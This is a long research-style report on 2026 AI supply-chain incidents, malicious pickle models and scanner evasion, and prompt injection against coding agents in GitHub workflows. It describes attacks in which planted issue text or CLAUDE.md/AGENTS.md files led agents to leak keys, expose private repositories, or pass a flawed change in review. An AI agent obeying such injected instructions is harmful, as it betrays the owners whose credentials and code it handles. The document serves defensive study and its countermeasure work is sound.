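An AI tool may have helped to expose the owner's token without anyone directing it to. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites LiteLLM's observation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes the user's GitHub token in the text it exchanges with a model. A gateway that logs this traffic also stores the token. LiteLLM later corrected parts of its early account, and GitGuardian's summary does not mention Claude Code, so this step is plausible but less certain than the leaked key. In March, LiteLLM had also fixed a separate bug that could write customers' credentials into logs. Because a gateway carries everything its users send to a model, its logs can be as sensitive as a password store.

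This time the official container images, which had been safe in March, carried the malware. The bad build was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and in the image registries for about two and a half hours, including under the tag "latest". Teams that pinned an older version were safe again, but Kubernetes files that gave no version defaulted to "latest", so restarting a container could have pulled the malware.

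### Stolen AI keys for sale

Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the October malware first sent data. In particular, the attacker checked whether the keys could reach the AI models hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service.

A stolen AI key can be resold without any further break-in, because access to strong models costs money. Drawing on work by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Business Standard (2026) describes a gray market in which thieves collect long-lived AI keys and route other people's requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations". The buyers often get a steep discount on the official price, while the owner of the key gets the bill. Unit 42 calls this "token jacking" and says some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed. It partly blames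 the companies themselves, because they often give developers' accounts high spending limits so that people can experiment.

The March campaign exposed many credentials that could be sold in such a market. Kurmi and SOCRadar both count 157 organizations that exposed OpenAI keys, about 7% of those in the data. Amazon keys (about 320 organizations) and GitLab tokens (about 308) were each exposed by more. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering the campaign's data as a bundle of more than 150 gigabytes. AI keys are one of several types of credential for sale, but they are unusually easy to turn into cash.

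### The same weeks without AI

GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) lists four attacks within 12 days in March, one on LiteLLM and three on conventional software. TeamPCP used stolen credentials to plant its malware in the GitHub actions of KICS, a scanner for infrastructure files, where it stayed for about four hours on March 23. On March 31, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript web-request library with over 100 million weekly downloads.

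The incident most similar to LiteLLM's involved telnyx, a Python library for a telephone and messaging service. PyPI traces the malicious releases of both packages, which carried the same kind of malware, to the same Trivy compromise. The telnyx releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's.

| Project | Date in 2026 | How attackers got in | Part AI played |
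|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | February 17 | npm token that the team had failed to revoke | Target, and probably the way in |
| Trivy | March 19 | Access left over from a February theft | An autonomous agent carried out the February theft, according to SOCRadar |
| KICS | March 23 | Stolen credentials | None known |
| LiteLLM | March 24 | Publishing credentials exposed to Trivy | Target |
| telnyx | March | PyPI token exposed through Trivy | None known |
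| axios | March 31 | Maintainer's account | None known |
| LiteLLM | October 21 | Administrative key left in a public repository | Target; a coding agent may have exposed a token |

Attackers got into LiteLLM through an unpinned dependency and long-lived credentials in March, and through an unrevoked key in October. Any of these weaknesses could have compromised a library unrelated to AI. Being an AI product mattered more for what the attackers could take. LiteLLM is designed to hold the keys for every model provider a company uses, and the October malware tried to read them from its database. The malware also looked for the login files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

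Cline is the only case in the table where the attacker probably got in through an AI agent in the victim's own pipeline. As in the February theft from Trivy, a privileged workflow acted on something a stranger had submitted. But the Trivy thief had to open a pull request, which developers already know to distrust, while at Cline a sentence in an issue title was enough. Rizwan compares Cline's setup to giving every GitHub user access to a command line. The mistake was not unique to Cline, as the security company Aikido had already described the same misconfiguration.

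On March 31, a software company published the full source code of its AI coding assistant, more than 512,000 lines, because of a packaging error. GitLab includes the leak with the attacks from those weeks, although no attacker was involved, because an automated check of the package's contents would have stopped it.

### What the reports leave out

A bug in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery in March. According to SOCRadar, the malware started so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to the package. McMahon noticed when it crashed inside Cursor, an AI code editor. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* recounts that Khan was reading the attackers' public Telegram channel that morning when they announced another large attack. Quieter and more competent attackers would have gone undetected for longer, and perhaps some did. The Cline release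 was also conspicuous because it installed a well-known program on people's computers. Nobody knows how many similar tokens thieves have taken but not used.

An attack through an agent may be especially hard to reconstruct. GitHub's hosted runners disappear after each job, and an agent leaves much the same record whether the instruction it follows is malicious or legitimate. If Khan hadn't routinely checked Cline's build history, the January failures might have looked like ordinary build trouble. The Hacker News (2026) quotes advice to watch for the sudden absence of attestations, which alerts users to a bad release but doesn't show how someone stole the credentials.

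Victims write the first accounts, often before they know what happened. On February 11 Cline told Khan that it had revoked every publishing credential and that its users did not need to do anything. Six days later it had to correct both statements. LiteLLM's October status updates contained assumptions that its investigation later disproved, though the company left them online with a pointer to the corrected version. Its 40-minute figure for March was still on its pages, and in other companies' reports, months after PyPI had published a longer duration.

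Security vendors, which have products to sell, wrote many of the later accounts. Kurmi's article, for example, lists the exposed organizations and then describes his company's monitoring software. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and SOCRadar, also a vendor, did the most to lower them. But readers should check what was counted before accepting a number from a headline.

None of these incidents involved a poisoned model, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a backdoored ticket classifier might never raise suspicion. A stolen publishing credential is easier to detect because it tends to produce a release that nobody on the project remembers making, and someone eventually asks about it.

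## Scans of public code: flagged models inside shipped software

Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, but researchers can also look for unreported exposure by searching public code for models that a security scanner has flagged as dangerous. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, by three researchers at Adelaide University, reports that 3,757 of 16,977 flagged models (22.1%) were named in code on GitHub. The risk depends on what a model file can do to the program that loads it and on how often the scanner is right.

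### How loading a model can run code

Loading a model's weights shouldn't run any code, but many models come as pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Some objects need a particular function to rebuild them, but Python doesn't limit the instructions to harmless functions, so a file can make the computer that loads it run any command. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that used this to steal credentials or give an attacker remote control. The invented team's program loads its ticket classifier inside the production container, so a hidden command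 would run next to the database password.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most common library for building such models, has by default used a restricted loader that rebuilds only a short list of approved types. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader cannot load. The maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, turn off the restriction to let their models load, so anyone who uses flair loses the protection without choosing to.

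A model can also come with ordinary program code. Existing libraries can't run a new model design, so the publisher puts Python files in the model's repository. If the user sets the trust_remote_code option, the loading library downloads those files and runs them with the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code. That is only 1.7% of the 2.1 million they examined, but it includes the well-known language model DeepSeek-R1.

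Model scanners mostly skip the Python files that run when a model loads, because they examine model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of these scanners over the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in those Python files. Semgrep, a general code checker, raised warnings in 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, mostly about unsafe use of pickle. Those warnings point to careless programming and are not evidence of attacks.

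### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only weight values, so loading one does not run any code from the file. If the team's classifier came in this format, its uploader could not hide a command in the weights file.

The weights still need a program to interpret them. The team has to trust the installed library that does this or, if the model needs its own code, run the uploader's Python files again. The weights may also contain behavior that an attacker trained into them, and the format doesn't show who made the file.

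Many publishers have converted their models but kept the old pickle files. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still contained a pickle file in March 2025. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle. Repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month, but the count is per repository, so it doesn't show which file people loaded.

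Other replacements for pickle are less safe than they look. The Keras library and Skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models, store a model as a structured text description. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in them, each of which let a model file run code during loading even when the user had chosen the supposedly safe method. The maintainers have since fixed them. Unlike safetensors, these formats describe the whole model, so the loader has to turn the description back into working code, and an attacker can write a description that produces harmful code. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python.

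### Where the flagged models turned up

The 16,977 flags come from Protect AI, a security company that scans the models on Hugging Face and publishes its findings in a database called Insights DB. The flags cover code that could run when someone loads the file, unsafe operations that could run while the model is in use, and hidden changes to a model's structure that alter its answers to certain inputs.

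For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, the Adelaide researchers searched GitHub for exact matches to the model names flagged as of January 2026. They also looked for packages published by the matching repositories. On Hugging Face, they searched for fine-tuned models that declare a flagged model as their base, and for hosted applications (Spaces) whose code names a flagged model.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
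|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Published packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the 185 packages are container images, the closest thing in the study to shipped cloud-native software. But the researchers counted packages from any repository whose code refers to a flagged model. An image from such a repository may contain the model, download it at startup or never use it.

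The GitHub count also includes a lot of test code. The most common model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model that Hugging Face publishes for automated checks. After the researchers excluded test files and code in languages other than Python, 817 of the original 5,040 repositories remained, about a sixth.

In other ways the counts are too low. A search for exact names misses programs that assemble a model's name as they run, and it cannot reach the private repositories where most companies keep their products. It also misses any dangerous model that Protect AI's scanner failed to flag.

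Unlike a copy, a fine-tuned descendant would not usually contain a command hidden in its parent's pickle file. Fine-tuning normally loads the parent's weights, adjusts them and writes a new file, so the command would run on the computer of whoever does the fine-tuning but would not usually carry over. The descendant does inherit the parent's learned behavior, and often its unsafe format. Consistent with this, only 57 of the study's 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent have one that Protect AI also flagged. Among the 419 descendants, 43 are flagged themselves.

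The descendants are also little used. Together they had 22,963 downloads, an average of 55 each, and the descendants of a single model accounted for more than half of the total.

### One classifier, followed downstream

The model lxyuan/distilbert-student is a small classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and it has over 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its weights come as a pickle file that could run code when loaded. The researchers found its name 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, more repositories than for any other flagged model that they report. These repositories include Spark NLP, a language-processing library from John Snow Labs, and Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office work.

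Activepieces names the model in its Hugging Face plugin, and the project publishes container images built from that code. Four other repositories that name the model also publish images for production use. The study treats these images as containing the model. But the Activepieces plugin is a TypeScript file and pickle is a Python format, so the plugin more likely sends text to a copy of the model running elsewhere. In that case, the image holds only the model's name, and a malicious pickle file would threaten whoever runs that copy.

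The risk is more direct in the 82 hosted applications that use the model, because some of them load it themselves. An attacker who replaced the model under the same name could run code on the servers behind those applications' public web pages, unless their code pins an exact version.

Only four of the model's 24 fine-tuned descendants use safetensors, and the others are in the older format. Most of the 24 have never been scanned, but scans of several others produced warnings about what their pickle files import. A company that adopts one of these descendants would not find it by searching for the flagged model, because its name and uploader are different.

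None of this shows that the model is malicious. The researchers at one point describe the flagged files as confirmed malicious, but the evidence they cite for this model is a warning that the file could run code, which thousands of ordinary models would also trigger.

### Four patterns and no checks

To see how developers use flagged models, the researchers analyzed 1,156 Python files from the 817 remaining repositories. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and converted each file into a graph that records which values flow into which operations. Software then searched the graphs for structures that recur around the placeholder and found 809. The researchers removed those contained in larger ones and sorted the remaining 195 into four patterns.

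In the simplest pattern, the developer writes the model's name directly into the call that downloads or loads it. In the most widespread pattern, which appears across 12 frameworks, the program stores the name in a variable and uses it a few lines later. The name may also pass through a function the developers wrote, so someone reading the final loading step can't see which model it loads. In the last pattern, the program loads the model only if a condition is met.

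The conditions were practical ones, such as whether a copy was already on the machine, rather than security checks. Across all four patterns, the researchers found no code that verified a file's hash, source or contents before loading it.

However, the method could have missed some precautions. It looks for common structures, so it would not find a check that only a few careful developers wrote. It also removes most text values from the graphs to reduce clutter. Developers pin a Hugging Face model by adding a commit hash as text to the loading call, so the analysis probably could not have detected pinning. The finding is good evidence that verification is not routine, but it gives little indication of how many projects pin their models.

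The researchers separately looked for places where the code loads a flagged model by a method that could trigger the flagged problem. They found 554 and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 272 of the 553 cases, the loading function has no protective setting. In another 261, the developer either switched a protection off or left the setting out, and the count does not separate the two. Leaving it out used to be dangerous in PyTorch, but since version 2.6 PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default. Code that omits the setting can therefore be unsafe on an old installation and protected on a new one.

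The count also includes 16 uses of Keras that leave out the safe_mode setting. Digregorio and colleagues note that this setting is on by default for the current file format, so some of these cases are less dangerous than the total implies. The 48 places that set trust_remote_code for a flagged model are a clearer warning, because developers did so explicitly.

### What a flag is worth

A flag usually means that a file contains something that could run code, as many legitimate models do. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". Insights DB sorts models into safe, unsafe and suspicious. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes how users can dispute a finding.

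The security company JFrog (2025) examined every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. Many of the alarms came from one common Python function that attackers can abuse but image-recognition models also use for ordinary purposes. JFrog sells a competing scanner and published the figure to promote it. The alarms it reviewed also came from a different tool than Protect AI's, so the percentage can't be applied to the 16,977. Still, JFrog's explanation for the false alarms is plausible, and the Adelaide list contains similar cases. The flagged model with the most direct descendants on that list, 100, is YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its maker, Ultralytics. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an earlier study by the same Adelaide team, reports that attackers did once reach Ultralytics'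 users, but by publishing altered versions of the company's Python package that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners.

Searches for models that actually attack their users find far fewer. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or roughly one in 900. The two searches used different samples and tools, which may explain the gap. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

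The totals also depend on what counts as a problem. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, three times as many as the Adelaide researchers took from the database nine months later. The smaller list may leave out models marked only as suspicious. By either count, flagged models are hundreds of times as numerous as those in which anyone has found an attack, and the 22.1% measures how often developers name models that deserve a closer look.

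### How well scanners work

A company could take that closer look with its own scanner. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners at eBay on specimens they had built, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. Pradhan and colleagues ran a harsher test. They hid attacks designed to avoid detection in 3,000 models, then tested five tools on these and on 3,000 popular Hugging Face models that they presumed harmless. One of the tools was PyTorch's restricted loader. Another, ModelTracer, loads a model and monitors its effects on the system, while the other three only read the file.

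| Tool | Lan and colleagues: malicious caught (of 70) | Harmless flagged (of 65) | Pradhan and colleagues: malicious caught (of 3,000) | Harmless flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | not tested | not tested |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | not tested | not tested | 2,039 | 54 |
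| ModelTracer | not tested | not tested | 2,681 | 0 |

ModelAudit and Fickling catch attacks by flagging almost everything. Lan and colleagues deliberately made most of their harmless samples hard to classify by using unusual loading code, so ModelAudit's 60 false alarms may overstate the problem. That explanation doesn't apply to Fickling's 2,834 false alarms, which were for some of the most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face. A team that gets an alarm for 94% of the models it tries will soon stop reading the alarms.

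ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 specimens in the eBay test, though all 67 verdicts were correct. It failed to finish on 48 of the malicious specimens, which would get through any pipeline that treats a missing verdict as a pass. Treating a missing verdict as a failure would stop all 70 malicious specimens and wrongly reject 20 harmless ones, a third as many as ModelAudit. Lan and colleagues don't propose this rule, but their counts support it, and the ticket team would need only one line in its pipeline's settings to adopt it.

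The rule would not help against the attacks in the harsher test, where ModelScan examined every malicious file and passed it. Overall, the five tools missed the attack in 48.5% of their scans of malicious models. The hardest of the three attack types escaped detection 63% of the time, and it also got past most of the restricted loader's checks and all five scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads. Pradhan and colleagues designed these attacks to defeat scanners, so the miss rates apply to a capable attacker, not the typical malicious upload. Their hardest attack also requires the victim to install a package from the attacker, which a team can refuse to do.

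Restricting what a model file can do while loading avoids having to judge the file in advance. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out, from each machine-learning library's source code, which functions its models legitimately need, and blocks all others. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their collection and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Users would be tempted to turn it off when harmless models failed to load, just as flair's maintainers turned off PyTorch's loading restrictions.

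Most people never run a scanner and rely on the label on the model's page. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited flaws they had found, which had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of component that can hold code.

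In the same study, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a site that scans its uploads. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the reaction is understandable, because users can't tell from a "Safe" label whether a scanner examined the file and found nothing or no scanner could read it.

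## AI agents in build workflows: scans and live tests

Model scanners don't help with AI agents in a pipeline, because the danger comes from the text the agents read. Cline's issue-sorting agent showed what a stranger might do with one such workflow. Researchers have since searched thousands of public workflows for the same weakness, and others have attacked the agents of four providers in real repositories. The search found flaws in fewer than 4% of the workflows, which seems to conflict with the live tests, where some attacks succeeded at every provider.

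### How a stranger's text reaches an agent

The attack on Cline used an issue title, but a description, a comment or a pull request can also work. Workflows that run agents often copy such text into the prompt, where the model cannot reliably distinguish it from the maintainers' instructions. An outsider who writes the text may then be able to steer the agent into using whatever permissions it has.

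Coding agents are still fairly rare in build workflows. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active public repositories and found coding agents in 6,345 of them, or about 3%. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%.

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers describe a task in plain language, then compiles the description into a workflow. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25,014 of these workflows and their logs from a 90-day period. Schedules started 45% of the logged runs, and issues or comments started about 15%. Strangers don't start most runs, but their text can still reach scheduled ones. For example, a nightly job that sorts new issues reads whatever people wrote in them.

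### Steering the agent or steering a script

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways text from outside can do harm and illustrates both with a simplified workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue, one job puts its title and description into a prompt, asks Codex to choose suitable labels and collects the answer as a structured list. Another job reads the list, and a script attaches each label to the issue. The workflow lets anyone trigger the agent, which is understandable for a tool that sorts strangers' issues.

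In a prompt-to-agent attack, the issue contains instructions, and the agent follows them with whatever tools and permissions it has. In a prompt-to-script attack, the agent only has to give a bad answer, because a script acts on the answer with the script's own token, without checking that it is a sensible list of labels. Removing the agent's tools therefore does little against prompt-to-script attacks.

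A wrong label can do harm because some projects use a label to show that a maintainer has approved an issue for further work. An attacker who could get that label attached might pass this approval check.

GitHub publishes a workflow template that asks a model to summarize each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. The original version pasted the model's answer into a shell command, so a quotation mark in the answer could end the intended text and cause the shell to run whatever came after it. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but existing copies don't update automatically, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

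In Google's official example for sorting issues with its Gemini agent, the script checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue number belonged to an issue the agent had been asked to sort. An attacker could therefore have used a malicious issue to change the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

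### 496 flaws in 13,392 workflows

To find out how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 ready-made actions that developers use to add AI to a workflow. Only 21 let developers restrict who can trigger the AI. The team then collected 13,392 workflows that use such actions, from 10,792 repositories, and wrote a program that traces outsiders' text into a prompt and from the model's answer into later scripts. The program drops a path if a guard, such as a list of permitted users, blocks outsiders.

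The program flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, about 3.7% of the total. Nobody had previously reported 343 of the flaws. The other 153 were already public but still unfixed.

The researchers call the 496 cases "confirmed", meaning that they read each workflow and concluded that an outsider could exploit it, but they did not attack the repositories. Reading a workflow can show that an outsider's text reaches the prompt and that nothing blocks it, but not whether the model would follow it. Maintainers had sent 26 responses by publication, and in 24 cases they accepted the report or fixed the flaw.

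Many of the affected workflows may not matter to anyone. The researchers prioritized the 187 of 343 new cases whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one recorded successful workflow run, so the other 156 (45%) had neither.

The flaws were also very unevenly distributed. The table compares the number of workflows that use each action with the number of confirmed flaws.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Share |
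|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The ai-inference action sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. It can't run commands or edit files, so it isn't an agent, and the weak point is the script that a developer wrote to use the answer. Excluding this action lowers the share of flawed workflows from 3.7% to roughly 0.8%. The two actions at the bottom of the table are the only widely used ones with a control on who may trigger them. That control probably explains much of their better record, because developers seldom add a guard of their own. Outside text could reach a model in 881 workflows. Of these, 335 had an effective guard supplied by the action, and only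 56 had one written by the workflow's developers (some had both).

### What the scan could miss

Wang and colleagues checked for flaws their program had missed by running four other scanning tools on the same workflows and reviewing 400 alerts that it had not raised. Thirteen were real flaws. The other tools raised several thousand such alerts, so at the same rate about 190 would be real flaws, or fewer if the tools often flagged the same workflow.

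A larger gap is that the scan covers only workflows that use a published action, while a developer can also install an agent on the runner and start it with a command. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 28% of new agent workflows did this in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7% in the second quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that used a provider's dedicated action fell from 74% to 42%. A scan of published actions therefore misses a growing share of new agent workflows.

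The program also looks only for text that the workflow itself inserts. Wang and colleagues suggest a safer design in which the agent receives only the issue number and fetches the text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's words from the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads the stranger's words, and the program would presumably report nothing.

For these reasons, 496 is better read as a minimum. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged 4,174 GitHub workflows open to hijacking.

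### Attacks in disposable repositories

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026; first released in June and since revised) tests whether agents follow a stranger's instructions by running attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, its software creates a new public repository, installs a workflow in it and opens a malicious issue or pull request. After the agent finishes, the software checks what happened and deletes the repository. The workflows came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, mostly unchanged from the providers' published examples.

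The eleven scenarios include stealing credentials, getting a flawed change past an AI reviewer, listing the owner's private repositories and running up the owner's bill for model use. Not every scenario applied to every workflow. Of 23 combinations the researchers tried, 15 succeeded, and all five runs of each combination had the same result. Every provider had at least one failure that the researchers rated as high severity. At Cline, for example, an issue posing as a routine diagnostic request led the agent to post a list of the owner's private repositories where anyone could read it. (That test used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.)

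The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked everywhere, because it only requires the agent to do more of its normal work. The damage was small. A maximum-length pull request cost the owner up to $1.11, so a hundred would cost between $32 and $111.

Isbarov and colleagues also ran a comparable set of attacks through three established benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 69 cases they could compare, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the three benchmarks, wrongly rated 10 of those 14 as safe (71.4%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the real outcome 80% of the time, the same score a benchmark would get by calling every attack harmless.

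Simulated tests can miss attacks that work, mainly because a simulated runner is empty. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the runner leaves the workflow's token in a file, and several attacks tell the agent to read that file. In a simulation the file doesn't exist, so the attack appears to fail even when the model follows the instruction. The 14 successes are a small sample, and the benchmarks weren't designed for pipelines, so these results provide little evidence of the benchmarks' value elsewhere.

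Simulations can also overstate risk. A language model helping the researchers suggested hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. The attack worked all five times from the owner's account, but when the researchers tried it as outsiders, GitHub never started the workflow.

### Why a file did more than a description

The attacks that worked best used a configuration file inside the pull request rather than its description. Before starting work, a coding agent loads a file with a particular name, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, in which a project's owners explain their conventions. It treats the contents as the owners' own instructions. When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow usually copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, so the agent loads any configuration file the contributor has added or changed, although nobody has approved it.

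Of the nine models tested, six refused every attack in a description or an issue except the one on the owner's bill, and seven followed instructions in a configuration file. In one pair of tests, the researchers told Google's agent to reveal the key it uses to reach its model. The instruction failed in every run with all three Gemini models when it was in the description, and succeeded in every run when it was in a configuration file. In a further test of two attacks on Claude, all ten rewordings of each attack succeeded through the file and failed through the description.

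Isbarov and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the model from the program around it. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in a description, but the surrounding program loads the configuration file as trusted, and the model then can't distinguish a stranger's file from the owner's. Providers can't simply remove that trust, because an agent free to ignore the file would also ignore the project's real conventions.

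Training may still help. Of the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. The researchers used a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, to reword their attacks but did not test whether it resisted them.

In one of these attacks, a pull request adds a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a configuration file saying that a separate team reviews that sort of code. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but did not report it when the file was present. The attack needs no stolen credentials or commands. If a contributor did this to the invented ticket team, a colleague would see a clean AI review and a normal log, and might well approve the change.

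GitHub withholds secrets from forks' pull requests, which gives only partial protection. This prevented theft of the Gemini key, so to test that attack the researchers had to switch Google's workflow to the trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets, an option Google documents with a warning. But withholding secrets doesn't stop a contributor's file from changing what the reviewer looks for.

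Two of the attacks, written for Claude, also succeeded outside GitHub, through a configuration file on GitLab and Hugging Face, five times out of five. On Hugging Face, stealing a token also worked through the description. The researchers wrote the workflows for these two platforms themselves, so the results are better evidence about the method than about either company's own products.

### What each countermeasure costs

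Isbarov and colleagues then tested defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks under each defense to see how much the defense interfered with useful work.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
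| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| All three plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the runner takes one line in the workflow file, the persist-credentials setting, and had no drawbacks in these tests. The researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without AI. It doesn't protect the model service key, which the agent's own program holds.

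Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that depended on running commands, but it could not stop an attack that makes the agent overlook something in review, since that takes no tools. Removing the agent's power to merge has a similar limit. A misled agent can no longer merge a bad change by itself, but its review is just as wrong, so all nine attacks still count as successes in the table.

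The configuration files in the tests were in Markdown, so removing Markdown files keeps the agent from reading the contributor's instructions. It also hides legitimate changes to documentation. The protection may not last, because Google's and Anthropic's agents now accept custom commands or tools in other formats, which the researchers did not test. Each new format would need its own entry in the filter.

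Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack, but many public projects want an agent that also responds to outside contributors. On these figures, a team that accepts this restriction gains nothing from adding the other three measures and loses one more ordinary task. The other measures would still be useful if a malicious configuration file had already reached the main branch, because the author check covers only who makes the request. The test had five ordinary tasks, so each one lost counts for 20%, and small differences in the last column shouldn't determine which measures a team chooses.

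GitHub also lets projects require a maintainer to approve each run. The researchers left this option out of the comparison because the review would no longer be automatic. The agent is as exposed as before once a run is approved, so approval only helps if the maintainer first checks the contribution for instructions aimed at the agent.

### Instructions about prompt injection

A precaution that takes less effort is to tell the agent not to follow instructions from untrusted sources, but few developers do this. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) read the instructions in a sample of GitHub Agentic Workflows. Of the 288 that they could label, 9.4% mentioned prompt injection. One of Microsoft's, for example, tells the agent to treat the text of issues and comments as untrusted input.

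The other 90.6% may still have protection, because the researchers labeled only the plain-language instructions, and these workflows keep their permissions and limits in a separate block of settings. A warning in the instructions doesn't make a workflow safe. Wang and colleagues didn't count such warnings as guards, because the model reads the warning and the attack in the same prompt. A setting gives stronger protection. In one workflow from Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project, the instructions limit the agent to one comment, and a setting blocks any further comments even if the agent doesn't follow the instructions.

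Khelifi and colleagues also found that 108 of 365 projects (29.6%) take the instructions for at least one of their workflows from someone else's repository. If that repository's owner rewrites the instructions, the agent's behavior changes the next time the project regenerates its workflow. The instructions are a dependency, as a package is, but they are written in English, and checks for known flaws in packages don't cover them.

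### Few flawed workflows, failures at every provider

The scan and the live tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked how many workflows let a stranger's text reach a model without a guard, while Isbarov and colleagues assumed that a stranger can start the agent and asked what happens next. Both results can be true if most projects keep strangers out but agents often fail in projects that let strangers in.

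Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of the agent workflows that start from an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them. They got this figure by automatically analyzing workflow files in repositories with at least 300 commits, and they warn against treating it as a security assessment. Worryingly, only 55% of the 327 workflows that use the trigger giving outsiders' pull requests access to secrets have such a restriction.

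Most of the 13,392 workflows in the scan never insert outside text into a prompt, so they could not have had the flaw the scan looked for. Among the 881 that do, 59% had no effective guard. For a team that wants AI to handle issues opened by strangers, 59% is a more useful figure than 3.7%.

The scan and the live tests overlap less than they seem to. Most of the flaws the scan found involve GitHub's ai-inference action, which the live tests did not include. The scan tracks the text of issues, pull requests, comments and commit messages but not the files inside a contribution, so it would miss workflows vulnerable to the configuration-file attack, the most reliable attack in the live tests.

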